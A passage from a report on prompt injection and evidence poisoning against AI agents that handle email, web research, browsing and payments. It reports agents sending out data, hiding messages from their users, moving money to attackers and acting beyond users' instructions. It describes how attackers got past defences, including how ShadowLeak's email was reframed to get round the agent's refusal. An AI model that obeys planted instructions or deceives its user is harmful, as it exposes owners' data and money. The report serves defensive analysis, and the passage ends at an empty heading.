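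ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent in 2025, used a crafted email to make the agent search a connected Gmail inbox and send private data to an attacker's web address. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the researchers reported that all their repeated controlled attempts succeeded. The request came from the provider's servers rather than the user's computer, so a firm monitoring its own machines might not detect it. In 2026, Microsoft disclosed at least two more information-disclosure flaws in 365 Copilot, *CVE-2026-42824* and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, both of which it had already fixed.

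### The LLMail-Inject challenge

Gruss and his colleagues spent about three months examining Copilot before they found EchoLeak. A public challenge run by Microsoft and academic partners better shows how a larger and more varied group of attackers performs. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes the challenge's two phases, held between December 2024 and April 2025, in which 839 participants made 461,640 submissions.

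Each submission was one email to a simulated assistant. A simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent mail or answer a question about it. The attack succeeded if the email made the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. On the hardest level, the message also had to contain a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox. Participants couldn't see the assistant's reply, but they learned which parts of the attack had worked and could try again without penalty. They also knew in general terms how the defences operated.

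The assistant ran on either Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and the organisers tested four defences, first separately and then all at once:

- *Spotlighting* marks the text of the emails, for instance by replacing the spaces between words, and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text.
- *Prompt Shield* is Microsoft's commercial classifier, which reads the text and flags likely attacks.
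- *TaskTracker* compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails, looking for signs that its task has changed.
- *The LLM judge* is a second language model that checks the emails for injected instructions.

In the first phase, about 3,000 of the roughly 371,000 emails submitted, or fewer than 1%, passed the defences and produced exactly the right message. Another 21,400 would have produced it if a defence hadn't flagged them, so detection stopped about seven out of every eight working attacks.

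The defences look weaker when success is counted by team instead of by email. On the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat the classifier, and 32% beat the LLM judge. Even with every defence running, about 17% of teams succeeded. Successful teams made an average of 89 failed submissions before first beating the classifier and 506 before first beating the judge, though the numbers varied widely between teams. A firm whose assistant resists 99% of hostile emails could still lose its data to an attacker willing to write a few hundred.

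The classifier did poorly because many of the attacks resembled normal work email. One successful submission read like a note from a stressed colleague asking for a small favour. Abdelnabi and colleagues later reran the defences on emails from the first phase that had triggered the sending tool. Two versions of the classifier caught 60% and 68% of these emails. The LLM judge caught 99.4%, though it costs more to run.

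In the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. This time nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the organisers changed many things at once, dropped the two levels in which the assistant searched the mailbox, and received only about a quarter as many submissions as in the first phase.

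The collected attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest. Replayed without being adapted to these models, they succeeded in 58% of cases on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 then wrote 500 new emails based on the techniques that people had used. Without any revision after failures, 18% of these emails succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2.

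### A live inbox in 2026

LLMail-Inject used a simulated mailbox and a single kind of attack. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, ran the OpenClaw agent on a real server, with a working Gmail test account and a cryptocurrency wallet that held a small balance. They combined ten ways of presenting an attack with five goals, which gave 50 email scenarios for each model. One goal was to send a summary of recent private messages to an outsider. Others included transferring cryptocurrency and switching off the server's firewall. A scenario counted as a success only if the agent achieved the attacker's goal because of the email. The paper, last updated in May 2026, reports these results:

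| Model | Successful email scenarios, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 (20%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 (12%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3 (6%) |
| GLM-5 | 3 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 (2%) |

Fifty scenarios are too few for a precise ranking. If they were a random sample of such attacks, one success in 50 would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 11%. The test was also static, meaning that it used a fixed collection of known attacks, so nobody reworded an email after it failed. The figures are stronger evidence that attacks on these agents could succeed than that they would fail 80% or 98% of the time.

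Attacks through email were much less successful than attacks through group chat, where all 15 scenarios succeeded on every model. Zhao and colleagues traced the difference to OpenClaw, which labelled messages from other members of a chat as the user's own words but labelled email as tool output. The chat attacks were also worded differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, but it suggests that a developer's choice of label can matter more than the choice of model.

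The researchers then added a filter for suspicious text and fixed rules that checked each tool call before it ran. With GPT-5.3-Codex, these defenses stopped every attack in the collection and interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls during ordinary work. The researchers had written some of the rules with these attacks in mind, and they don't present the result as general protection.

### Harms that the user does not see

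An email agent can also do harm by withholding information from its user. An attacker might, for example, send an email instructing the agent to mark a message about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. This may be harder to detect than a stolen file or an unauthorised payment, which leaves a trace that somebody may find later.

Suppose this happens to the small firm. The owner asks on Monday what needs attention, and the assistant lists four messages. A fifth, from the tax office about a deadline, is still in the inbox but marked as read. The summary looks fine because the four items in it are accurate. The owner would have to go through the inbox to notice the missing message, which is the job the assistant was supposed to take over. The owner may learn of the deadline only when a penalty notice arrives, and could easily take the omission for an ordinary mistake by the model.

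The assistant's final answer is a poor check on what it did, because the model that read the hostile email also writes the answer. The same weakness helped hide the EchoLeak attack, in which Copilot left the attackers' email out of its references. A record of the assistant's tool calls would show that it had marked the tax office's message as read, as long as the surrounding software kept the record and the model couldn't edit it. But if the assistant only left the message out of a summary, without touching the message, the record wouldn't reveal the omission. The owner would need a separate list of everything that had arrived to notice it.

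The success rates from LLMail-Inject and LivePI don't cover attacks that make an assistant hide a message. Participants in LLMail-Inject scored only if their email made the assistant send a message, and none of LivePI's five goals involved hiding one. Hiding an email may be easier than stealing data, because it requires no forbidden tool call and no way to send data out.

### What an email agent needs

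An email agent has to read new messages, including some from strangers, or it can't do its job. Most of its other permissions are useful but open to restriction:

| Permission | Use to the owner | Use to an attacker | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read new mail | Summaries and sorting | A way to instruct the agent | Known senders only |
| Search old mail and files | Background for replies | Contracts, customer data, reset links | Only the conversation or folder at hand |
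| Draft replies | Less typing | Little, until somebody sends the draft | Plain text without images or links |
| Send without approval | Routine mail goes out unattended | A way to take data out and pose as the owner | The owner presses send |
| Mark as read, archive or delete | A tidy inbox | A way to hide messages | Labels that leave every message visible |

Most of the risk of data theft comes from the "lethal trifecta", which here means an agent that reads strangers' mail, can search the whole mailbox and can send data out without a person's approval. A firm that takes new customers by email has to keep reading strangers' mail, but it can restrict the search so that an email about an invoice doesn't bring password resets or staff contracts into the agent's context. It can also require a person to approve each outgoing message, as Microsoft does in Outlook, where Copilot can write a message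 but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft acknowledges that this makes the product less convenient.

Removing the sending tool is not enough, because EchoLeak worked on Copilot when it had no such tool. The program that displays the agent's answers must also refuse to load outside images, and the owner should be wary of links in those answers. With those limits, the assistant could still summarise new mail and prepare most replies, but the owner would have to click to send each message. The limits would do little for the owner who missed the tax deadline, because an agent needs only permission to read mail to produce a misleading summary.

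## Agents that search the web and read documents

A research agent searches for text written by strangers, sometimes on hundreds of pages, whereas an email agent reads what strangers choose to send it. Anyone who can publish or comment on one of those pages can try to influence the recommendations in the agent's report, and the user usually reads only the report.

### From question to report

Suppose the small firm starts selling at outdoor markets, and the owner asks the assistant which portable power station to buy. The assistant splits the question into parts, runs some searches, opens the most promising results and takes notes. It searches again for whatever is still unclear, then writes a report with citations. Outsiders can influence the material in many places:

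| What the assistant uses | Who can influence it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Search ranking | Sellers, advertisers, search services | Writing pages to rank well, buying ad slots, inserting results |
| Page text | The site's owner | Any claim or instruction |
| Hidden page elements | The site's owner, suppliers of ads and scripts | Text that people can't see, or a separate version of the page for agents |
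| Images | Whoever supplies the picture | Words or altered details that the model picks up |
| PDFs | The document's author | White or tiny text |
| Reviews and forum threads | Anyone with an account | A comment on a page that already ranks well |
| Code repositories | The maintainer, anyone who can report a problem | Text in the project's description or in a problem report |

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 34 studies of these risks. It stresses that what a research agent reads early affects what it searches for next, so one page can lead it to more of the attacker's pages. Only nine of the studies looked at this planning step. None specifically tested pages that show agents one text and people another, an old trick of search-engine spammers. An agent's owner who followed a citation to such a page would see nothing wrong.

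An attacker can exploit an agent that searches the web and reads documents in two ways. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, so that it does something other than its task, such as sending out data from a connected account. In evidence poisoning, the attacker supplies false or slanted evidence instead of instructions, so that the agent reaches the attacker's conclusion while doing the task it was given.

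### Hijacking a research agent

ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack, hijacked ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Radware, which discovered the attack, gives an example in *ShadowLeak*. A user asks the agent for a report on the day's emails about a new employee. In one email, the attacker tells the agent to find the employee's name and address in another message and then open a URL that contains them. The agent does this without asking the user or showing anything on the screen.

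The first versions of the email failed. The agent identified a plain request to send out personal data as malicious, and it rejected a claim that the user had asked for this. But it displayed part of its reasoning, which helped the researchers work out what was stopping them. Later versions sometimes got the agent to open the address, though without the data. The version that worked presented the task as a routine personnel procedure and had the agent disguise the data, so that the software carrying out the agent's requests let them through. ShadowLeak's perfect record in repeated tests applies to this final email, which followed an unstated number of failures, not to the average hostile email.

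EchoLeak's discoverers had to get around a list of approved sites, but Radware saw no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open. Such a limit would interfere with a research agent's job, which is to visit pages nobody has approved in advance.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* dates publication to 18 September. Radware expected the same approach to work through shared files, calendar invitations and code repositories, but demonstrated it only with Gmail.

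A research agent can also leak data without being hijacked. Luo and colleagues describe a test, MosaicLeaks, in which a model that saw only an agent's search queries could infer facts contained in the private company documents the agent was working with. Agents that did better at their tasks tended to leak more, because they put more context into their queries.

### Browsing as the user

The ShadowLeak victim had chosen to connect Gmail, but an agent that works inside the user's own browser may be able to use accounts that the user never chose to connect. When the owner of the small firm signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a token, which the browser sends with every later request so the owner doesn't have to retype the password. If the assistant uses the same browser while the owner is signed in to the payroll service, webmail and the bank, its requests carry the same tokens,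 and those sites treat its clicks as the owner's.

Browsers normally prevent one website from reading what is on another. This protection doesn't constrain an agent, which can read a hostile forum post in one tab and then open the owner's webmail in the next with the post still in its context. Any page the agent visits could therefore carry an attack, and that attack could misuse most of what the owner can do on any signed-in site. If there are ten such sites with five consequential actions on each, an attacker who controls a single page has 50 actions to target, not counting sequences of actions.

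Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* makes a similar point about its own product. Pages, embedded documents, advertisements and scripts can all carry hostile instructions, and a browser agent can fill in forms, click buttons and download files. (A later section covers how often such attacks succeed.)

In July 2026, the firm Manifold Security reported a flaw in the browser extension Claude for Chrome. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that Claude had nine built-in tasks that started when the user clicked, but it never checked whether a person had made the click, so another extension could fake one. According to TechRadar, the tasks included reading Gmail, opening Google Docs, checking the calendar and changing sales records.

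The attack works only if the victim already has a rogue extension that can run scripts on the claude.ai website (The Hacker News, 2026). In the default mode, Claude also asks the user to approve the task. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task runs silently, which raised the flaw's severity score from 7.7 to 9.6 out of 10. Manifold told Anthropic about the flaw on 21 May and confirmed on 7 July that the attack still worked. By then Anthropic had released eight more versions (IANS Research, *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar*, 2026).

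The nine preset tasks were part of an earlier fix. Hackread's *ClaudeBleed Vulnerability Lets Hackers Hijack Claude Chrome Extension to Steal Data* describes how an extension with no special permissions could take control of Claude, steal private files and send email. In May, Anthropic responded by restricting outside programs to these tasks. Attackers could no longer write their own requests, but they could still use Claude's access.

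Claude is a confused deputy here, much like Hardy's compiler. The rogue extension may lack permission to open the user's mail, but Claude has it. The attack works without any model misreading anything. Programmers can fix this flaw completely, because the browser already marks artificial clicks and Claude only has to reject them. The fix wouldn't protect Claude from hostile text on the pages it visits.

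Attackers could exploit another flaw, since patched, without a rogue extension. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports that a malicious website could silently send prompts to Claude, which could then act in the visitor's logged-in sessions.

### Evidence poisoning

Suppose the assistant has no accounts and can only search the web. A hijacker would find little to steal, but the owner will still spend money based on its report. A dishonest seller of power stations can therefore manipulate the evidence the assistant finds without changing its task.

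An attacker who plants text on the web must first get an agent to find it. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants and antivirus software, to three open-source research agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Differently worded questions on the same topic repeatedly led the agents to the same Reddit threads and other pages that anyone can add to. An attacker can therefore comment on one of these pages instead of trying to get a new page to rank in search results.

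The team simulated such comments by altering the search results the agents received, without changing any real page. They added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the excerpt from one page. That page came up in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent, and the final report named the invented entity in 22% to 37% of all runs. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so current products may do better. Current products also differ in how often they cite pages with user-written content. Such pages made up about 12% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports, while OpenAI's Deep Research cited only three in 176 reports.

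To be misled by a false document, an agent must also accept what the document says. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) placed false documents directly among an agent's sources and measured how often its report adopted their conclusion. The tests covered 100 research tasks and two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. The documents contained no instructions. No report reached the false conclusion without them, but on average 54.7% did after a single document was added in the style of a paper from a reputable institution. Adding more documents raised the average only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three.

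Documents styled as papers succeeded in 61.0% of cases, compared with 37.5% for those styled as social media posts. Timing made a larger difference. Documents present from the start succeeded in 40.5% of cases, while those that arrived just before the agent wrote its report succeeded in 85.5%, perhaps because the agent had no time left to find contrary evidence. Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The team had to give Gemini the documents as local files, which it may give more weight to than web pages.

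Before the test, five models with web search, including the three that later ran the agents, checked each document separately. The team kept only the documents that all five classified as misleading. The three agent models could identify a falsehood when asked to check one document, but they often failed to do so during a long research task.

### Why instruction detectors miss it

Luo and colleagues compared hijacking and evidence poisoning in the same experiment in November 2026. They built a small closed web about invented products in 20 categories, including portable power stations. One product in each category was clearly the best, and without an attack the agents chose it every time. The attacker could add three pages to promote the third-best product. The table gives the share of runs in which that product became the agent's top pick, over 100 runs per figure with Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash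 and Kimi-K3:

| Content of the attacker's pages | 18 genuine pages on the category | 6 genuine pages |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the product | 0% | 6% |
| Praise and an instruction to AI assistants | 5% | 1% |
| An invented test measure on which the product does best | 16% | 28% |

Praise had little effect because most other pages contradicted it. Nobody else had written about the invented measure, so no page contradicted it, and the agents usually searched for more information.

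The researchers then added a detector that looks for text trying to command an AI. It caught every page that contained an instruction and flagged no genuine pages. But it missed every page about the invented measure, so the agents chose the attacker's product just as often as before.

The detector had nothing to find because those pages contained only claims about power stations. A fabricated test report can use the same sentences as an honest one, so the assistant has to compare the claims with something outside the page to tell them apart. A perfect barrier between instructions and data, like the one a parameterised query gives a database, would not help either. The assistant would correctly treat the false report as data and still base its recommendation on it, because its owner wanted it to use test reports that way.

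Other simple checks have similar problems. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tried three filters for unnatural writing and found that the planted passages read more smoothly than genuine forum posts. Checking citations confirms that a source contains a claim but not that the claim is true. Blocking all user-written pages stops attacks through forums but also removes the owners' experiences that make forums useful to a buyer.

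Telling the agent to look for independent confirmation works better. With two of Luo's models, this cut the attacker's success from 20.0% to 8.8% of runs. But it also made the agents overcautious. When there was no attack, they chose the best product in 86.2% of runs instead of 100%, mostly because they declined to choose. Zhu and colleagues gave DeerFlow a similar instruction, and its rate of false conclusions fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%.

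Results in Luo's test varied widely by model. With few genuine pages, Qwen3.8-Flash picked the attacker's product in 47.5% of runs and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 7.5%. DeepSeek's reports all mentioned the invented measure, but it rarely determined the ranking, so a model can read poisoned evidence and still weigh it sensibly. All three models ran with extended reasoning switched off. The test's small search engine also returned the attacker's pages in nearly every run, whereas a seller on the open web would have to compete for that exposure.

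### Prompts hidden in academic papers

Scientific publishing has faced both kinds of attack. Some researchers who review papers for journals and conferences pass the work to a language model, often against the rules. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found prompts addressed to such models in 17 papers from 14 universities in eight countries, The Japan Times reported. The prompts were in white text or extremely small type, so human readers would miss them. Software that extracts the text of a PDF can still pass them to the model as ordinary text, as *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) confirmed for common tools.

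Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 papers on the preprint server arXiv that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers. In ten, the instructions were to give a positive review; in three, to recommend acceptance; and in two, to do both. The other three specified which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. The true number may be higher, since authors could have removed a prompt after review and before posting the paper.

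One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the prompt as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules. Lin doesn't accept this defense, because a trap could have asked for any odd phrase and these prompts all asked for praise. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) called the practice misconduct and compared such authors to people who offer a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one (quoted in Willison, 2025).

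It is unclear whether the prompts got any paper accepted. Lin found no such prompts in published, peer-reviewed papers. In Lin's tests, the prompts had no effect when the user asked the model for criticism.

ICML later used the same technique against reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of the 2026 conference hid an instruction in every submitted PDF, telling any model that read it to include two randomly chosen phrases in the review. In experiments shortly before the submission deadline, most frontier models complied more than 80% of the time. Adding a phrase is harmless, so these models may have been more likely to comply than if the text had demanded a better score. The organisers caught 506 reviewers using a language model after agreeing not to, and rejected 497 papers those reviewers had submitted.

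NeurIPS, another large conference, adopted the method later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer initially rejected a paper after finding a hidden prompt in it, mistakenly thinking that its authors had planted it.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that by September 2026 some AI reviewers resisted hidden prompts much better than others, and that manipulation was moving towards subtler rewriting. Editors can expose prompts hidden in white text by comparing the words in the file with the words visible in an image of the page, but they have no such test for a paper that presents genuine results in a flattering way.

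Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, measured how much flattering presentation can raise a paper's score from an AI reviewer. An automated system rewrote parts of each paper, such as the abstract, related work and discussion, but left the experiments, figures and numerical results alone. It submitted each draft to the reviewer, read the review and tried again, for up to eight rounds. With Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini as reviewers, 75.1% of papers gained at least one point out of ten, and the average gain was 1.21 points. Ordinary polishing did not explain the effect, though some of the gain could be a fair reward for clearer writing. Rewriting that changed how the reviewer interpreted the results worked best, while attempts to answer the reviewer's criticisms often backfired.

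## Agents that handle money

A misleading report about power stations costs the owner money only if the owner buys one. If the assistant can also make payments, an attacker no longer needs the owner to make the purchase. Redirecting a payment also gives the attacker money directly, whereas they would have to find a buyer for a stolen customer list.

Many criminals already know how to collect fraudulent payments. US consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, up 25%, according to Federal Trade Commission figures cited in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Those criminals mostly deceived people, but they could use the same bank accounts to collect money from a deceived agent.

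Payments can also be hard to undo. The owner may be able to restore a deleted email from a backup. A cardholder can dispute a purchase, and the card issuer can often recover the money from the seller. After a bank transfer, the sender's bank may only be able to ask the receiving bank to return whatever is left in the recipient's account. On most cryptocurrency networks, nobody can reverse a confirmed transfer.

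Banks therefore try to stop bad payments before they go through, partly by checking who has logged in. A login was good evidence that the customer had chosen the payment, although someone might have deceived them into choosing it. With an agent, the login can be genuine even when the agent took the payee from a stranger's email. Panellists quoted by American Banker warned that banks had built their fraud and identity checks for humans, not for agents using a customer's own credentials. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

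### A two-cent transfer at Bunq

Bunq is a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Its app includes an AI assistant that answers questions about the customer's account. On 29 April 2026, the security company Blue41 published a test in which a transfer of €0.02 made this assistant produce a phishing message. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe how it worked:

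1. The attacker sends €0.02 to the target and puts instructions in the description field, where a payer might normally write an invoice number.
2. The customer opens the app and asks the assistant about recent transactions.
3. The bank's software retrieves the transactions and adds them to the model's context, including the attacker's description.
4. The model follows the instructions and shows the customer a request to log in again. The request appears to come from the bank and can mention real transactions.

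This controlled demonstration moved no customer money; the only transfer was the two cents that carried the text. The assistant's output was a message, so a real thief would still have needed the customer to respond to it. Vissers and Van hamme do not name the model or report a success rate, so their test shows that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked.

The message would have been unusually convincing because it appeared inside the bank's own app. bunq's *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026) reports a survey that the bank used to promote its assistant. If the result is right, an attacker who controls the assistant's answers benefits from the same trust.

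Bunq already had filters against prompt injection. In Blue41's illustration, a filter catches a crude attack with high confidence, but a more careful attack is hard to distinguish from ordinary transaction data. Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email for a similar reason.

The attack is also cheap, since sending it to 10,000 customers would cost €200 in transfers. However, the attacker would need the customers' account details and a bank account to send from, which investigators could trace.

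Vissers and Van hamme discussed several remedies with Bunq, such as restricting links in the assistant's answers and giving the model fewer untrusted fields. For example, the assistant can add up last month's spending without reading payment descriptions, but it may need them to explain a particular payment. Blue41 and Bunq then confirmed that the bank's changes stopped the attack.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* describes a test of another banking assistant that went further than a phishing message. The victim uploaded a PDF with a new payee's details and asked the assistant to add the payee. The payee's name contained code, and text in the PDF encouraged the assistant to repeat the name in full. When the assistant did so, the victim's browser ran the code and the attacker took over the banking session. Programmers can fix the browser part of this attack completely by displaying the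 assistant's answers as plain text, but the assistant might still add the wrong payee.

### Following an invoice

The small firm's assistant needs three facts to pay an invoice: the payee, the amount and the account number. Suppose a printing company sends a genuine invoice for £1,200. An attacker can interfere at several points before the money leaves the firm's account:

| Stage | Payee | Amount | Account number |
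|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice arrives | The sender can pose as the printer or invent a supplier | The sender can inflate it | The sender can give their own |
| The assistant reads the PDF | Hidden text can give another name | Hidden text can give another figure | Hidden text can give another number |
| The assistant checks the supplier list | A similar name can lead to the wrong entry | The list holds no amounts | An earlier attack may have replaced the saved number |
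| The assistant writes the payment order | Hostile text from any source in the context can change it | Same | Same |
| The owner approves the order | The owner may notice a strange name | The owner may notice a strange figure | The owner is unlikely to know the right number |
| The bank pays | The bank may compare the name with the account holder's | The bank may query an unusual sum | The money goes to this account |

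A thief has good reason to change only the account number, because the rest of the payment is correct. The firm does owe the printer £1,200, and the owner expects the payment to go out on Friday. A spending limit wouldn't stop the theft. The owner may learn of it only when the printer asks why it hasn't been paid.

The bank may not catch a changed account number either. Under Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026), Citi processes payments by the numbers the customer provides, and the customer is responsible for losses from a wrong account number. The customer also acknowledges that the login procedure is "not intended to detect errors in the contents of my instruction". Banks in the UK and some other countries compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account before sending a transfer. That check can catch a changed number, but only if somebody acts on the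 warning. An assistant that has just read a false notice about the printer's new bank might dismiss the warning.

A better check uses information that the attacker can't change through the assistant. Ordinary software could compare each account number with a supplier record that the assistant can read but not edit, and hold any payment to a new number. Someone at the firm would then phone the printer on a number the firm already had, not the one on the invoice. This call is the usual precaution against false invoices, which criminals used against human bookkeepers long before agents existed (a later section covers their use against email agents).

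### What a signed mandate proves

Since 2025, technology and payment companies have published protocols that give banks and sellers more evidence of what a user has authorised than a login does. Google announced one of the best known, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. In AP2, the user signs a *mandate*, a digital document that records what they have authorised.

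A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The user's device keeps the private key and uses it to compute a signature from the exact contents of the mandate. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of the price has changed.

In the version that Google announced, a purchase with the user present works roughly like this:

1. The owner asks the agent for a power station, and the agent finds one.
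2. The seller prepares a *cart mandate* that lists the product, the price and the terms, and signs it to guarantee the offer.
3. The owner reviews the cart on a trusted screen and signs it too.
4. A separate *payment mandate* tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

The owner can also authorise a purchase in advance by signing an *intent mandate*. The mandate might let the agent buy any power station that meets a certain specification and costs less than £800, before Friday. The agent then completes the purchase without asking again.

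A valid signature on the cart proves that somebody with access to the owner's key approved this product at this price, and that nobody has altered the cart since. This is an improvement on a shared password. If a hostile page hijacks the agent after the owner has signed, the agent can't replace the power station with gift cards, because the signature would no longer match. A cart mandate resembles one of Hardy's capabilities because it permits only this purchase.

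The signature can't prove that the owner had good reasons to approve the cart. Suppose the agent has read the invented test results from the previous section and recommends the dishonest seller's power station. The owner trusts the recommendation and signs. The seller is real, the price is correct, and both signatures are valid, but the invented results had misled the agent before there was anything to sign.

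Invoices have the same weakness. If the assistant takes the account number from a forged invoice and the owner signs a mandate containing it, the signature protects the wrong number from later changes. In a dispute, the signature could also be used as evidence that the owner approved the payment. If the agent writes the summary that the owner reads, the summary could show the printer's old number while the mandate contains the thief's, so the signing software has to display the mandate's actual contents.

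An intent mandate leaves a hijacked agent more freedom. Under the mandate above, it could buy an overpriced power station for £799 from the attacker's own shop without breaking any of its conditions. It couldn't spend £8,000, so the mandate limits the loss without preventing it. Tighter conditions would reduce the loss further, but to write them the owner would have to do more of the shopping.

Other protocols certify different parts of a purchase. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets an agent pay with a token that works for only one seller and up to a set amount. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a seller check that Visa has approved a visiting agent. A hijacked agent would pass that check because it is still the agent Visa approved.

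According to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*, American Express's system is meant to ensure that agents' purchases reflect verified user intent, and the company is extending its purchase protection to these purchases. This protection could help when the signature is valid but the purchase was a mistake, depending on what the company agrees to cover.

### Cryptocurrency agents

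An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet is an especially good target. Whoever controls the wallet's private key can send its contents to any address, usually within minutes, and no bank reviews the transfer.

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), Patlan and colleagues at Princeton University tested attacks on ElizaOS, an open-source system for building agents that trade and transfer cryptocurrency. An ElizaOS agent can talk to many people on several platforms and keep what they write in a shared memory. In their demonstration, an attacker messaged the agent on Discord and planted a false record about where transfers should go. When another user later asked the agent on X to send cryptocurrency to a particular address, the agent sent it to the attacker's address instead.

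The second user did nothing wrong and never saw the hostile message. A signature over the user's request would have helped only if the wallet software had also compared the request with the outgoing transfer. That comparison would have stopped the attack because the address in the transfer was not the one the user had given. The invoice case is harder to protect in this way because the owner asks the assistant to pay a supplier and leaves it to find the number.

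In a public game in November 2024, the organisers gave an agent called Freysa control of a prize fund of real money and told it never to pay the fund out. Anyone could pay a fee to send it a message, and the fees increased the prize. After 481 messages failed, the 482nd misrepresented what the agent's payment tool did, and the agent released about $47,000. The game is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents lose money, because the organisers invited players to attack the agent directly. But it shows that one successful message can empty a fund even after an agent has refused hundreds of others.

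### Banks and outside agents

In autumn 2026, US banks and the makers of personal agents clashed over access to customers' accounts. Meta launched a personal assistant, Muse, in September. Later that month, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

The banks then began to block agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes their positions in mid-October. Citi did not let outside agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions, but customers could still give certain approved services read-only access. Bank of America wanted a human to approve money leaving an account, and planned to keep its restrictions until it had worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. JPMorgan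 Chase would not admit outside agents until it had finished building its own protective tools. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called such access "just too risky", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026).

On 22 October, Axios reported that banks had found agents in customers' accounts, and that some of the agents seemed to be acting beyond their users' instructions. An Axios reporter told CBS News in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that many customers had broken their banks' terms by giving an agent their username and password.

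It is unclear how much harm this had done. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, wrote four days later that nobody had verified the most alarming claims. Morgan Stanley, which had blocked outside agents, had seen no rogue ones. Charles Schwab's chief executive said the brokerage was blocking few agents because people were not yet using them much for their finances. An agent can also exceed its instructions by mistake, without being attacked.

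Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that agents could move idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%, while the average US checking account pays 0.1%. On $10,000, a customer would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. Banks would therefore have a reason to restrict agents even if agents were perfectly secure, though this doesn't make the security concerns false.

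Agent makers have shown their position mainly through their products, which are more useful if they can pay bills and move savings. These companies may get an approved way to access bank accounts. Beliūnas reports that some banks now blocking agents are helping Meta design one. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) points out that banks already let budgeting programs such as Quicken access accounts, so a compromise is possible.

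Consumers who hand over their passwords evidently value the convenience, while a petition on the campaign site Civic Shout, *Tell Big Banks*, asks banks to require explicit approval before an agent moves money, to let customers revoke access immediately, and to investigate losses under clear procedures. The first demand is close to Bank of America's position. The petitioners and the banks disagree mainly about what happens after a loss.

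### Who bears the loss

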